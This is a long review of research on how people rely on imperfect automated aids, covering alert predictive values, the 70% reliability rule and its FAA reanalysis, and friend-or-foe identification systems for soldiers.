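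A common explanation for such shortfalls, described in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), is that people move their cutoff in the direction the aid indicates but not far enough.

### Noticing false alarms or fearing misses

Rice and McCarley (2011), in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use*, explained the asymmetry by how noticeable an error is (its salience), as Dixon and colleagues had already suggested. In Rice and McCarley's experiments, the asymmetry shrank when the aid did not present its false alarms as explicit messages. Wickens and Colcombe had also listed the obviousness of an aid's errors as a factor in how much people depend on it.

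Wiczorek and colleagues' results count against the simplest form of this explanation. Their aid showed a coloured cue on every trial, and students always found out when they had answered wrongly, so a miss was as visible as a false alarm. False alarms still reduced reliance. But people may pay closer attention to a cue that signals a target, and so remember its errors better.

A later experiment on simulated baggage screening, *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, tried to replicate an earlier finding that false-alarm-prone aids discourage people from relying on them more than miss-prone aids do, even when the two errors look alike. It found no general asymmetry in response times or accuracy. People did report targets faster with the miss-prone aid, but this would be expected if they trusted its rarer alerts more.

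Wiczorek and colleagues suggest another explanation. If people fear missing something more than they fear a false alarm, any loss of confidence in the aid, whatever its cause, would first make them less willing to trust its silence. They cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey. Schuler (2024) reports in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* that compliance in that study fell by about 25% when the PPV dropped from 90% to 70%, while reliance fell by as much when the NPV dropped only from 98% to 93%.

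That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ideal cutoff depends on the odds. In percentage points, PPV dropped four times as much as NPV. But the odds that an alert was wrong rose by a factor of 3.9 (from 1:9 to 3:7), and the odds that a silence was wrong rose by a factor of 3.7. People may therefore have been about equally sensitive to the two changes.

Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, in which students could give up two points to look at the image again, provides better evidence for the fear of misses. Their false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 80%. In the cancer-screening version, students often looked again after both kinds of cue from this aid, which is another form of the asymmetry. The asymmetry disappeared in the tissue-sorting version.

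Another aid in the same experiment was right 80% of the time for both kinds of cue, yet students looked again more often after "no target". They did so in the tissue version too, where neither answer should have seemed more dangerous. Wiczorek and Meyer attribute this to the images, which still either contained a 3 or didn't, so students may have treated the 3 as something they must not miss.

### Separate adjustment in Michigan

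Schuler, at the University of Michigan, combined 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. The share of alerts people followed without checking rose by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in PPV, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points for every 10-point rise in NPV. They checked less as either value rose. On average, checking became more common than following the aid without checking when the PPV fell below about 70% or the NPV below about 60%, though the checking figures come from only three studies of alerts and two of silences.

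This analysis can't be used to distinguish between the three accounts, because all three predict the relationships it found between compliance and PPV and between reliance and NPV. It didn't examine how compliance relates to NPV or how reliance relates to PPV.

Schuler's own experiment is more informative. In a simulated drone mission, 125 students had ten seconds per trial to keep a drifting circle on target with a joystick, while an aid announced whether four photographs contained a threat. Looking at the photographs meant leaving the tracking screen. Each group of 25 used an aid with the same hit rate and false alarm rate, but threats appeared on between 10% and 50% of trials, so the PPV and NPV differed. Nobody told the students how good the aid was, but they learned their result after every trial. The table gives the share of alerts and silences that they accepted without checking, in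 the first and last 25 of 100 trials:

| PPV | NPV | Alerts accepted, first quarter | Alerts accepted, last quarter | Silences accepted, first quarter | Silences accepted, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 96% | 26% | 6% | 47% | 66% |
| 33% | 92% | 32% | 18% | 42% | 62% |
| 46% | 87% | 15% | 29% | 17% | 33% |
| 57% | 82% | 30% | 53% | 45% | 61% |
| 67% | 75% | 34% | 54% | 29% | 40% |

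In the two groups with the lowest PPV, compliance fell while reliance rose. A single general level of trust can't easily explain this, because it would have to fall and rise in the same people. The result is also hard to explain with the asymmetry account, because the group with a PPV of 18% was accepting two thirds of silences without looking by the end, even though more than four in five of its alerts were false.

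The experiment doesn't rule out a smaller effect of false alarms on reliance. The PPV rose from group to group as the NPV fell, so a strong effect of NPV could hide a weak effect of PPV. The middle group also accepted far fewer silences than the groups on either side. Schuler suggests that this group's aid was ambiguous enough to make people check more.

Most groups still checked more often than was good for their scores. Schuler estimated that looking at the photographs lowered the tracking score by about four points. A look could gain at most five points, and only when the person would otherwise have guessed wrong about the alert. The better guess is wrong at most half the time, so a look gained at most 2.5 points on average. The four-point estimate compares trials on which people checked with trials on which they didn't, so it may partly reflect differences in skill, but it would have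 to be much too high for checking to raise the total score.

Group averages also hid opposite habits. In an earlier experiment with 41 people and a similar task, Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, used an aid with a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 84%. Average compliance rose from 29% to 54% during the session and seemed to approach probability matching. But by the last quarter, about 15 people were accepting more than 90% of alerts without checking, and about as many were accepting fewer than 10%. For silences, 20 people were accepting more than 90% without checking, and 6 were accepting fewer than 10%.

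### Why the experiments disagree

False alarms may also make people trust silence less when they can't tell which of the aid's messages to distrust. Schuler reanalysed an experiment by Du and colleagues that varied what people knew about the aid. In one condition, 54% of the aid's alarms were correct (its PPV), 92% of its silences were correct (its NPV), and it was right 74% of the time overall. The silences were equally reliable for everyone, but people who knew the PPV and NPV accepted 85% of them without checking in the second half of the session. Those who knew only the overall figure accepted 49%, and those who knew the rates at which the aid correctly detected threats and correctly stayed silent accepted 36%.

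A follow-up with 78 students found no significant difference in reliance between people who knew the predictive values and people who knew nothing. But that aid had a PPV of 67% and an NPV of 75%, so there was little difference in reliability between alerts and silences for people to learn.

People can learn the same thing from feedback, but more slowly. Schuler's students saw their results after each trial and gradually came to treat alerts and silences differently. Participants in the gauge experiment had to find the aid's errors for themselves, and the aid gave a spoken alert only when it detected a failure. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Wiczorek and colleagues also gave it on every trial, and false alarms still affected how their students responded to green cues.

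How much other work people must interrupt to check for themselves probably matters as well. Wiczorek and colleagues' students had no other task and saw the image on every trial, whatever the cue, so they lost no time by using their own eyes instead of a green cue. The Michigan students had to leave the tracking task to check a silence, which gave them a reason to learn that silences were usually right. An operator with plenty of other work is more like the Michigan students, and a baggage screener who looks at every bag anyway is more like Wiczorek and colleagues' students.

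The two experiments also measured reliance differently. A person in the Michigan experiment can accept a silence because the tracking task is worth more points, even if they don't think the silence is strong evidence. A cutoff measures how much weight the person gives the cue, so it can detect doubts that never lead to a check.

### Some misses count more than others

People don't treat every miss as equal, although all these experiments do. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) showed participants sequences of images of people near railway tracks. Red ellipses marked the people that a simulated AI had detected, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. An instruction video told them that the AI only had to detect people and could not judge danger.

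In an experiment, 33 participants gave an AI that detected everyone an average rating of 95. The average fell to 66 when it missed people who were hard to see and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. The missed person's position mattered most. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the track within 40 metres of the train, the average rating was 36, but it was 82 when the person was off the track and more than 80 metres away. Participants marked the AI down for failing to notice danger, even though they knew it couldn't do that.

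A second experiment added false alarms, such as an ellipse on a safety vest that nobody was wearing. Participants gave sequences with false alarms an average rating of 79, against 65 for those with misses. For errors off the track, they judged misses more harshly only when the person was close to the train. In a third experiment, they rated sequences with both kinds of error about 6 points lower than sequences with misses alone, although false alarms alone had lowered ratings by 16.

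These are opinions about an AI, and the participants didn't have to act on its output. But they judged misses more severely than false alarms, even though they saw the original image beside the marked one, so neither kind of error was hard to notice. That fits the fear of misses better than salience. NPV also leaves out how serious a miss is, which people care about. An aid that overlooks one distant bystander in every 20 silences has the same NPV, 95%, as an aid that overlooks one person on the track in every 20, but Müller's ratings suggest that people would think far worse of the second aid.

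## The 70 per cent rule: how reliable an aid must be to help

Most of the experiments so far compared one imperfect aid with another, but someone deciding whether to install an aid needs to know whether people would do better without it. Human factors researchers often use the rule of thumb that an aid is worse than none if its overall reliability, the share of all its judgements that are correct, is below about 70%. The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon's review of earlier experiments, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007).

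### How Wickens and Dixon arrived at 70%

An FAA team later repeated the review. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon included an experiment only if participants could see the raw data, some participants worked without an aid, the paper gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability, and participants had seen the aid make errors or at least knew that it would. The rule therefore describes people who knew that their aid was imperfect.

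This gave 35 comparisons between people with an aid and people without one. Wickens and Dixon scored each as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 because the aid did significantly better than another aid that had scored 1, or −2 because it did significantly worse than one that had scored −1. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

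The number of experiments behind the 35 comparisons is unclear. The review's abstract gives 20 studies, while the FAA report by Rein and colleagues gives 16. But the FAA report lists nine studies kept from the review and eight dropped, which makes 17, so its figure of 16 looks like a slip. The abstract's figure may be a count of separate experiments, since some papers reported more than one.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because statistical significance depends on how many people took part as well as on how much the aid helped. In one helicopter experiment an aid improved performance by 0.97 standard deviations, but the gain was not significant and would score 0. In another experiment a gain of 0.43 was significant and would score 1.

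### The FAA's version

Rein and colleagues replaced the scores with effect sizes, the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They dropped studies without a proper comparison and added three others, giving 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line crossed zero, where the aid makes no difference to performance, at 65% reliability, close to the original figure.

The uncertainty was much larger, though. Rein and colleagues drew a million random samples from their 34 comparisons and fitted a line to each. The crossover point fell between 39% and 72% in 95% of them. No aid in the data was less than 60% reliable, so the lower part of that range is extrapolation. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the method treats the comparisons as independent and several came from the same experiment.

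Reliability explained only 24% of the variation in effect size, and no other measure explained more. Hit rate and PPV had no dependable link with how much an aid helped. False alarm rate seemed to have a weak negative link (p = 0.06), but the link turned positive when Rein and colleagues removed four extreme points.

Every harmful effect came from the drone missions and the gauge task, two studies by Dixon, Wickens and their collaborators. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies, the data have no crossover point. In an artificial visual search task, a 67% reliable aid improved performance by about three standard deviations, although aids with nearly the same reliability did great harm in the Dixon and Wickens studies.

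Part of the trouble is that the studies did not calculate reliability in the same way. Some counted the aid's correct silences as correct judgements. Others had no clear way to count them, since a drone's gauges are normal nearly all the time and nobody can say how many separate occasions for silence that makes. They divided the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. With *h* for the hit rate, that is

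$$\text{reliability without silences} = \frac{1}{1/h + 1/\text{PPV} - 1}.$$

Applying this formula to some of the aids in the FAA's data puts them all on one scale:

| Task | Reliability as reported | Hit rate | PPV | Reliability without silences | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge task, many false alarms | 60% | 100% | 56% | 56% | −2.4 and −2.2 |
| Drone mission, many false alarms | 64% | 94% | 67% | 64% | −0.8 and −0.4 |
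| Visual search, weaker aid | 75% | 75% | 23% | 21% | 1.0 and 1.8 |
| Visual search, better aid | 95% | 95% | 66% | 64% | 5.8 and 6.5 |
| Detection of rare signals | 95% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 0.4 and 0.5 |

The aid in the last row scored 95% because signals were rare, even though it missed most of them and most of its alerts were false. The better visual search aid and the drone aid are equally reliable when silences are left out, but they have very different effects.

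### Scoring the Conflict Probe

Rein and colleagues wanted to find out how reliable the Conflict Probe had to be to help controllers. This aid predicts losses of separation up to 20 minutes ahead, using flight plans and the aircraft's current speed and heading. Its warnings appeared only on the screen of the second controller in a team, and the FAA was considering showing them to the radar controller as well. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alerts.

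FAA engineers had tested improved versions of the Probe on recorded traffic from the Washington and Chicago centres. Controllers resolve most real conflicts before they happen, so the engineers shifted the times of recorded flights to create new conflicts. In the Chicago test, they counted each pair of aircraft that came within 30 nautical miles and 5,000 feet of each other as an event for the Probe to evaluate, which gave about 11,000 events.

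The improved Probe was 95% reliable in Chicago if all its correct silences counted, and 24% reliable if none did. That puts it either well above both versions of the rule or well below them. The rates that Rein and colleagues report imply that there were roughly 190 conflicts, and that the Probe caught nearly all of them, gave about 570 false alerts and was correctly silent about 10,200 times. If all correct silences counted, a device that never sounded would have been 98% reliable. Counting only about 900 of the Probe's correct silences would raise its reliability to 65%.

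Many of the silences concerned aircraft that no controller would have worried about. Rein and colleagues argue that a silence should count only as far as it informs the controller, and they concluded that working controllers would have to help decide which events belonged in the test. They also saw promise in PPV, which is easy to explain to controllers. The changes to the Probe had roughly doubled it, from 12% to 24% in Chicago, but their review did not set a minimum acceptable PPV.

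Even with a sound way of counting events, a reliability figure would not reflect the consequences of the errors. Suppose one container in 100 is faulty, and an aid flags every faulty container along with half of the others. The aid is right about half the time, well below the 70 per cent threshold. But an inspector who used to open all 100 containers can now open about 51 and still find every fault.

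### How an aid can be worse than nothing

An aid only adds information, and an ideal user could always ignore it. According to Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, such a user therefore gains at least a little from any aid that does better than chance. If their assumptions hold, there is no reliability level, 70% or any other, below which an aid makes an ideal user worse off.

The gain from an aid depends heavily on how accurate the person already is. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time about events that are real half the time, and its errors are independent of the person's. By Meyer and Kuchar's method, a person who is right 60% of the time alone could reach just over 70% with this aid. A person who is right 94% of the time alone, like the students in the gauge task, could reach just under 95%.

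Real users trust weak aids too much, as Meyer's students did when they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. Meyer and Kuchar compared their calculations with several such experiments and found that people also gave too little weight to good aids.

A simple model turns this failure to adjust into a crossover point. Suppose that a person who disagrees with the aid defers to it on some random share *w* of occasions, whatever its quality. If the person alone is right with probability *s* and the aid with probability *a*, the two together are right with probability

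$$w\,a + (1-w)\,s.$$

This is higher than *s* only when *a* is higher than *s*, so the aid helps if it is more accurate than the person and hurts if it is less accurate. The crossover point is therefore the person's own accuracy, which would be about 94% for the gauge task. For the drone targets that were very hard to see, it would be low enough for a 60% reliable aid to help, as one did. A crossover near 70% may then mostly reflect how difficult the tasks were in the available experiments. Rein and colleagues made a related point about air traffic controllers, who already perform so well that an aid with 80% or even 90% reliability might make them worse.

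Considering advice also takes time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) describes a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts it half the time. After rejecting it, they have less time left for the problem and are right only 40% of the time. Their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is worse than working alone, even though the aid is more accurate than they are. They would have to accept at least two thirds of the advice to do as well as they would alone. The example assumes that the person is no better than chance at telling good advice from bad, and anyone who could spot the errors would do better.

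Workload also explains why people keep using an aid that they know to be poor. Checking takes attention that another task needs, and Wickens and Dixon found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when people were busy. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites recent evidence that trust is a weaker predictor of how much people depend on automation when workload is high, so a busy operator may rely on an aid without trusting it.

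### Good aids that people waste

John McCarley, a psychologist who worked on the gauge experiment, has since studied the opposite failure. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, showed people images of random blue and orange dots and asked which colour was more common. The split was only 52 to 48. In some blocks of trials, an aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first, so participants could match its accuracy by copying it.

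Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with seven models of how two judges might combine their opinions. In the most efficient model, the person weighs the aid's evidence and their own according to how good each is. In a much cruder one, the person keeps their own answer if the aid agrees and in effect flips a coin if it doesn't. For example, a person who is right 84% of the time alone could reach about 95% by making the best use of the aid's yes-or-no answers. Flipping a coin over every disagreement would give 88.5%, which is worse than always copying the aid.

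Participants came closest to the two least efficient models, in which people settle disagreements roughly at random. Showing participants how strong the aid's evidence was made little difference. A related experiment, *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, found that people working with a similarly accurate aid were much less efficient than pairs of people working together.

Across several such studies, people with a highly reliable aid do worse than the aid would alone, while people with a weaker aid roughly match it. Short calls this pattern "ironic efficiency", a term that Bartlett and McCarley coined. In Short's own experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, people decided whether to close a school using a snowfall forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time. They relied more on the better forecast, but tended to rely on it less than they should have.

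Professionals can also reject good advice and follow bad advice. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from 223 people with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology, who each judged 24 cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice was right on 19 cases, or 79%, which is above the rule's threshold. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer only about 10% of the time. When the advice was wrong, it reduced their accuracy from 51% to 44%.

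In an experiment on judging art, people without professional training followed more of the good advice (31%) than professionals did, but bad advice also hurt them more, lowering their accuracy from 51% to 34%. People who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. So urging people to trust an aid either more or less is likely to reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

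### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

Overall reliability also doesn't reflect what the aid does for the person. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested the effect of this difference in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007). Eighteen people performed a "sensor to shooter" task, choosing which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One aid organized the information they needed. Three others went further and recommended engagements, to different degrees. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

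When the aids were right, people decided faster than they did unaided. When the 80% reliable aids were wrong, the three that recommended engagements reduced people's accuracy more than the one that only gave information. With the 60% reliable aids, errors by both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. A likely reason is that people who get recommendations that are usually right stop working through the alternatives, so they aren't ready to choose another option when a recommendation is wrong. People who get organized information still have to make the choice themselves. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee fully reliable recommendations to give users information instead, or at least a way to inspect the raw data.

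The 70% rule describes an aid's average effect, which is different from the harm done when the aid fails. In Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. However, the FAA's review includes a 2010 paper by the same two researchers in which a 67% reliable aid made almost no difference to controllers compared with no aid, and a 75% reliable one helped moderately. An aid can help on average and still leave people worse off when it fails, which matters a great deal if the failures are the dangerous cases.

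### When the reliability changes without warning

The rule also assumes that an aid has a single, constant reliability. Software updates, worn sensors and new surroundings can all change it, and the operator may get no notice.

Liu's analysis includes an experiment in which people chose chess moves with an AI's advice. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for the first 20 trials and 20% of the time for the last ten. In the ten trials before the change, this group chose a good move 70% of the time. In the next five, they did so 21% of the time, about what they would have scored by following every piece of advice. Their first choices, made before they saw the advice, did not worsen in this way. In the last five trials, they recovered to 33%. Of the 48 people whose earlier performance was good enough to measure against, only four returned to at least 90% of it.

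That was a very large drop, and most real ones are smaller. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how small a loss of reliability people notice. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had got worse.

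Tan and colleagues estimated how large a loss it would take for half of the participants to have pressed the button:

| Trials since training | Aid that began at 75% | Aid that began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.1 points | 9.7 points |
| 60 | 6.4 points | 7.1 points |
| 80 | 4.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

About half of the participants would therefore have gone 40 trials without reporting that an aid's reliability had fallen from 75% to 65%, the FAA's crossover point. They were checking every judgement the aid made and had been told to watch for a decline, so an operator with other work to do would probably take longer.

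The low thresholds after 100 trials are less impressive than they look. The fitted curves imply that a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a failure in the 75% aid when its reliability had not changed, compared with 9% for the 90% aid. A fall of 5 points from 75% adds five errors to an expected 25 in 100 trials, barely more than chance would produce. The same fall from 90% adds five errors to an expected ten, which should be easier to notice. Yet participants needed a larger fall before half of them would report a failure in the 90% aid. Tan and colleagues suggest that its good record made participants more inclined to attribute early errors to chance.

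Participants in both experiments could find out when the aid was wrong, but many operators can't. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people who learned the right answers adjusted their reliance on a chatbot's advice to its accuracy within a few interactions. It notes that such feedback is rare outside the laboratory, because people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't know, and the consequences of bad advice may come late or have several possible causes. Feedback is also rare for many alerts. If an alarm begins to miss rare threats, its operator will hear the same silence as before, perhaps for years.

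## Friend-or-foe identification aids for soldiers

There is little reliable evidence about friendly fire, partly because fast-moving battles don't preserve the sites, according to Bryant and Smith (2011) in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. Estimates for the two world wars therefore vary. Bryant and Smith cite a rate of 10% to 15%, while Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, puts reported deaths from friendly fire at about 2% of all casualties. Kogler reports that friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then directed the US Army to deal with the problem.

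Combat identification aids are devices that help a soldier or crew tell friend from foe before firing. Unlike a chemical alarm or a conflict alert, which responds to the danger itself, these aids respond to friends, so the soldier has to infer an enemy from the lack of a reply.

### How the interrogator and transponder work

During the Gulf War, allied vehicles carried fluorescent orange panels and infrared beacons so that friendly crews would recognize them. Dust and smoke often hid the panels, and enemy troops with the right equipment could see some of the beacons. A transponder reveals less to the enemy because it transmits only when it receives a valid query.

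The army's Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS) was for tanks and other vehicles. When the gunner measured the range to a target with a laser, or pressed a button, an interrogator sent an encrypted radio query towards the target. A friendly vehicle with a working transponder broadcast an encrypted reply. A light came on in the gunner's sight and a recorded voice confirmed a friend. If no valid reply arrived, the voice reported the target as unknown. According to Bryant and Smith, the exchange took less than a second and worked at up to 5.5 kilometres between ground vehicles. A version for infantry, the Individual Combat Identification System (ICIDS), paired a laser on the rifle with a radio transponder on the helmet.

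A "friend" response is almost always right because only a device with the current code can produce it. An enemy could trigger one by copying the signal or capturing a working transponder, so armies encrypt the exchange and change the keys often. An enemy standing close to a friendly soldier might also be identified as a friend because of that soldier's reply.

"Unknown" is much weaker evidence than "friend." The system gives it for an enemy, a civilian or any friend whose transponder doesn't reply. Kogler lists several reasons a friend may not reply, including battle damage, missing parts, flat batteries and, for some allied troops, never having had a transponder. Terrain can also block the signal. Engineers had estimated the infantry hardware to be about 99% reliable, but that figure excludes most of these cases. If one friendly soldier in five belongs to an army that hasn't bought the system,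 at most 80% of friends can reply, however good the hardware is.

### What "unknown" is worth

Kogler stresses that the system is not meant to recommend shooting. But a soldier who has to decide quickly may treat "unknown" as an alert that the target is an enemy. Used like this, the aid almost never misses an enemy, and its false alarm rate *f* is the share of friends whose transponders don't reply. If a share *p* of the targets are enemies and the rest are friends, the PPV of "unknown" is

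$$\frac{p}{p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

Suppose that 80% of friends' transponders work. If half of 100 targets are enemies, "unknown" comes up for 50 enemies and 10 friends, so it means an enemy 83% of the time. If only a fifth are enemies, it comes up for 20 enemies and 16 friends, and means an enemy 56% of the time. Civilians reduce the figure much further, because none of them has a transponder:

| Enemies | Friends | Civilians | Targets that come up "unknown" | Share of these that are enemies |
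|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 60 | 83% |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 36 | 56% |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 68 | 29% |
| 5 | 55 | 40 | 56 | 9% |

Better transponders hardly help where there are many civilians. In the third row, even if every friend's transponder worked, "unknown" would mean an enemy only 33% of the time.

A soldier can usually see something of the target too, so the aid's answer should change how much visual evidence the soldier demands before firing. Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives the ideal adjustment. The table below applies it to a soldier whose eyesight alone separates friends from enemies with a d′ of 2, where half the targets are enemies and 80% of friends' transponders work:

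| Cost of shooting a friend | Aid | Enemies the soldier shoots | Friends with no reply the soldier shoots | All friends the soldier shoots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as letting an enemy go | None | 84% | 16% | 16% |
| Same as letting an enemy go | Transponders | 96% | 42% | 8% |
| Five times as bad | None | 58% | 4% | 4% |
| Five times as bad | Transponders | 84% | 16% | 3% |

When shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, the aid halves friendly fire and the soldier also shoots more enemies. But a friend whose transponder doesn't reply is more than twice as likely to be shot as they would be if nobody had the aid. When shooting a friend is five times as bad, nearly all the benefit comes from shooting more enemies, and a friend whose transponder doesn't reply is over four times as likely to be shot. So even a soldier who uses the aid perfectly shifts some of the risk onto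 friends who can't reply, such as allies without the system.

The table may understate that risk, because it assumes that these friends look as much like friends as any others do. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes an experiment in which people shot more friends when a friend might have a conspicuous feature typical of the enemy. Allies in unfamiliar uniforms may also be the ones without transponders, in which case the soldier and the aid would both fail to recognise the same people.

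### Over-use and under-use

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse of automation as relying on it too much and disuse as relying on it too little. The army was already studying how soldiers would use the new aids in 1995, when Karsh and colleagues at its research laboratory tested how information from the Battlefield Combat Identification System (BCIS) affected the time people took to identify targets, and the errors they made, in simulated tank gunnery. They compared failing to identify an enemy to suicide, which suggests why a gunner might prefer to shoot at an "unknown".

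In the laboratory study *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), Dzindolet and four colleagues showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at the army base at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. The students had to say whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some had no help, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Misuse was more common than disuse (27% against 13%) at every level of reliability.

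If misuse means accepting the aid's wrong answers and disuse means rejecting its right ones, as the terms suggest, the gap between 27% and 13% shows that the aid influenced the students, but not that they trusted it too much. Misuse will exceed disuse for anyone who pays the aid any attention. A student who is right on 80% of slides without the aid, and ignores it, will have a rate of 20% for both. If the same student always copies an aid that is right 90% of the time, misuse is 100% and disuse is zero, but the student is right more often than before.

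More worryingly, the students weren't especially sensitive to how reliable the aid was, according to Kogler's summary of the study. Someone who gives a 60% reliable aid about as much weight as a 90% reliable one must be misjudging at least one of them. But the aid in this study judged whether a soldier was present, so either of its answers could easily be wrong. The study therefore can't show how people treat an aid with one trustworthy answer and one doubtful one.

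### Live ammunition and dark goggles

Kogler tested a simulated transponder aid with 12 military police at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in late 2002. They fired live rounds from M16 rifles at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away and stayed up for three or four seconds, or until hit. Friendly silhouettes wore standard US camouflage and enemy ones wore a tiger-stripe pattern. Ten enemies and five friends appeared in each run. The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest made conditions close to dusk.

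To use the aid, a soldier pressed a switch on the rifle and heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" through a headset. In some runs the aid recognized all five friends, in others it recognized three of the five, and in others the soldiers had no aid. Before each run, Kogler told the soldier which it would be. The rules were to shoot all threats on sight and to minimize shots at friends and non-combatants. Kogler's raw counts add up as follows:

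| Light through the goggles | Friends shot at, no aid | Friends shot at, aid recognizing 60% | Friends shot at, aid recognizing 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The aids did not appear to slow the soldiers' fire or make them miss more enemies. Soldiers missed about one enemy in eight with no aid or with the weaker one, and about one in eleven with the perfect one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Querying a target took 1.9 seconds on average, but soldiers with an aid fired at enemies after 3.3 seconds, compared with 3.4 seconds without one. Kogler suggests that soldiers made up for the query time by deciding faster.

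The weaker aid was more accurate than its "60% reliable" label suggests. If "unknown" counts as "enemy", the aid was right about 13 of 15 targets (87%), so its success doesn't conflict with the 70% rule.

Kogler interpreted the results with the darkest goggles as misuse, in which soldiers who couldn't see well relied on the aid and fired when it gave "unknown" for a friend. The soldiers' own reports support the claim that they relied on the aid more when they couldn't see well. They said they based about half of their decision on their own eyes with the clearest lenses, but less than a quarter with the darkest.

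The raw counts suggest that an "unknown" response from the aid did not make soldiers much readier to fire. With the weaker aid, no soldier shot at more than two friends in a run, which was the number that the aid failed to recognize. Soldiers with the perfect aid never shot at a friend. So it seems fair to assume that soldiers with the weaker aid fired only at friends who came up "unknown". If so, they shot at 38 of 72 such friends, or 53%. With no aid, soldiers shot at 46% of friends, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. In the darkest goggles, they shot at 71% of "unknown" friends with the weaker aid and 68% of friends with no aid.

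The soldiers seem to have used "friend" almost perfectly, but they probably should have given "unknown" more weight. Ten out of 12 targets identified as "unknown" were enemies (83%), compared with 67% of all targets. If shooting a friend and letting an enemy go were equally bad, an ideal shooter who could see as well as these soldiers would have fired at roughly three quarters of the friends identified as "unknown". The soldiers may have held back because they thought shooting a friend was much worse.

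### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Kogler told every soldier the aid's reliability, so the experiment can't show whether telling them made a difference. In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants use a simulated combat identification aid and told only half of them how reliable it was.

Comparing misuse with disuse can't show how much reliance is too much, so the researchers measured reliance as a shift in response bias, as Wiczorek and colleagues did with the cutoff *c* in their inspection task. Here *c* is how hostile a target has to look before the person fires, so it falls after "unknown" if the person relies on that answer. As Bryant explains, the experimenter sets the share of enemies and the payoffs, and so can also calculate the best possible cutoff for each condition. With equal bell curves,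 it is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{B} \times \frac{f\,(1-p)}{p}\right)$$

where *B* is what shooting an enemy gains and *C* is what shooting a friend costs.

For example, if half the targets are enemies, the two mistakes are equally bad and the person's d′ is 2, the best cutoff without an aid is 0. After an aid responds "unknown," the best cutoff is −0.80 if the aid recognizes 80% of friends and −0.46 if it recognizes 60%. Someone whose cutoff falls from 0 to −0.3 with the 80% aid is relying on it too little, and someone whose cutoff falls to −1.2 is relying on it too much.

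Bryant reports that participants who didn't know the aid's reliability had difficulty estimating it. Those who knew it trusted the aid and relied on it appropriately. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But belief and reliance were not closely correlated, which Bryant takes to mean that trust mediates between the two.

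This contrasts with the simulated chemical plant in Berlin, where people's estimates of the PPV predicted their responses better than stated trust did. The Berlin students had better grounds for an estimate because they had practised with feedback. The measure may also matter, because the ideal shift in *c* is smaller for people with a higher d′. People with the same belief about the aid but different d′ should therefore rely on it to different degrees. That would weaken the link between belief and reliance even if everyone behaved rationally, though it doesn't explain why trust did better.

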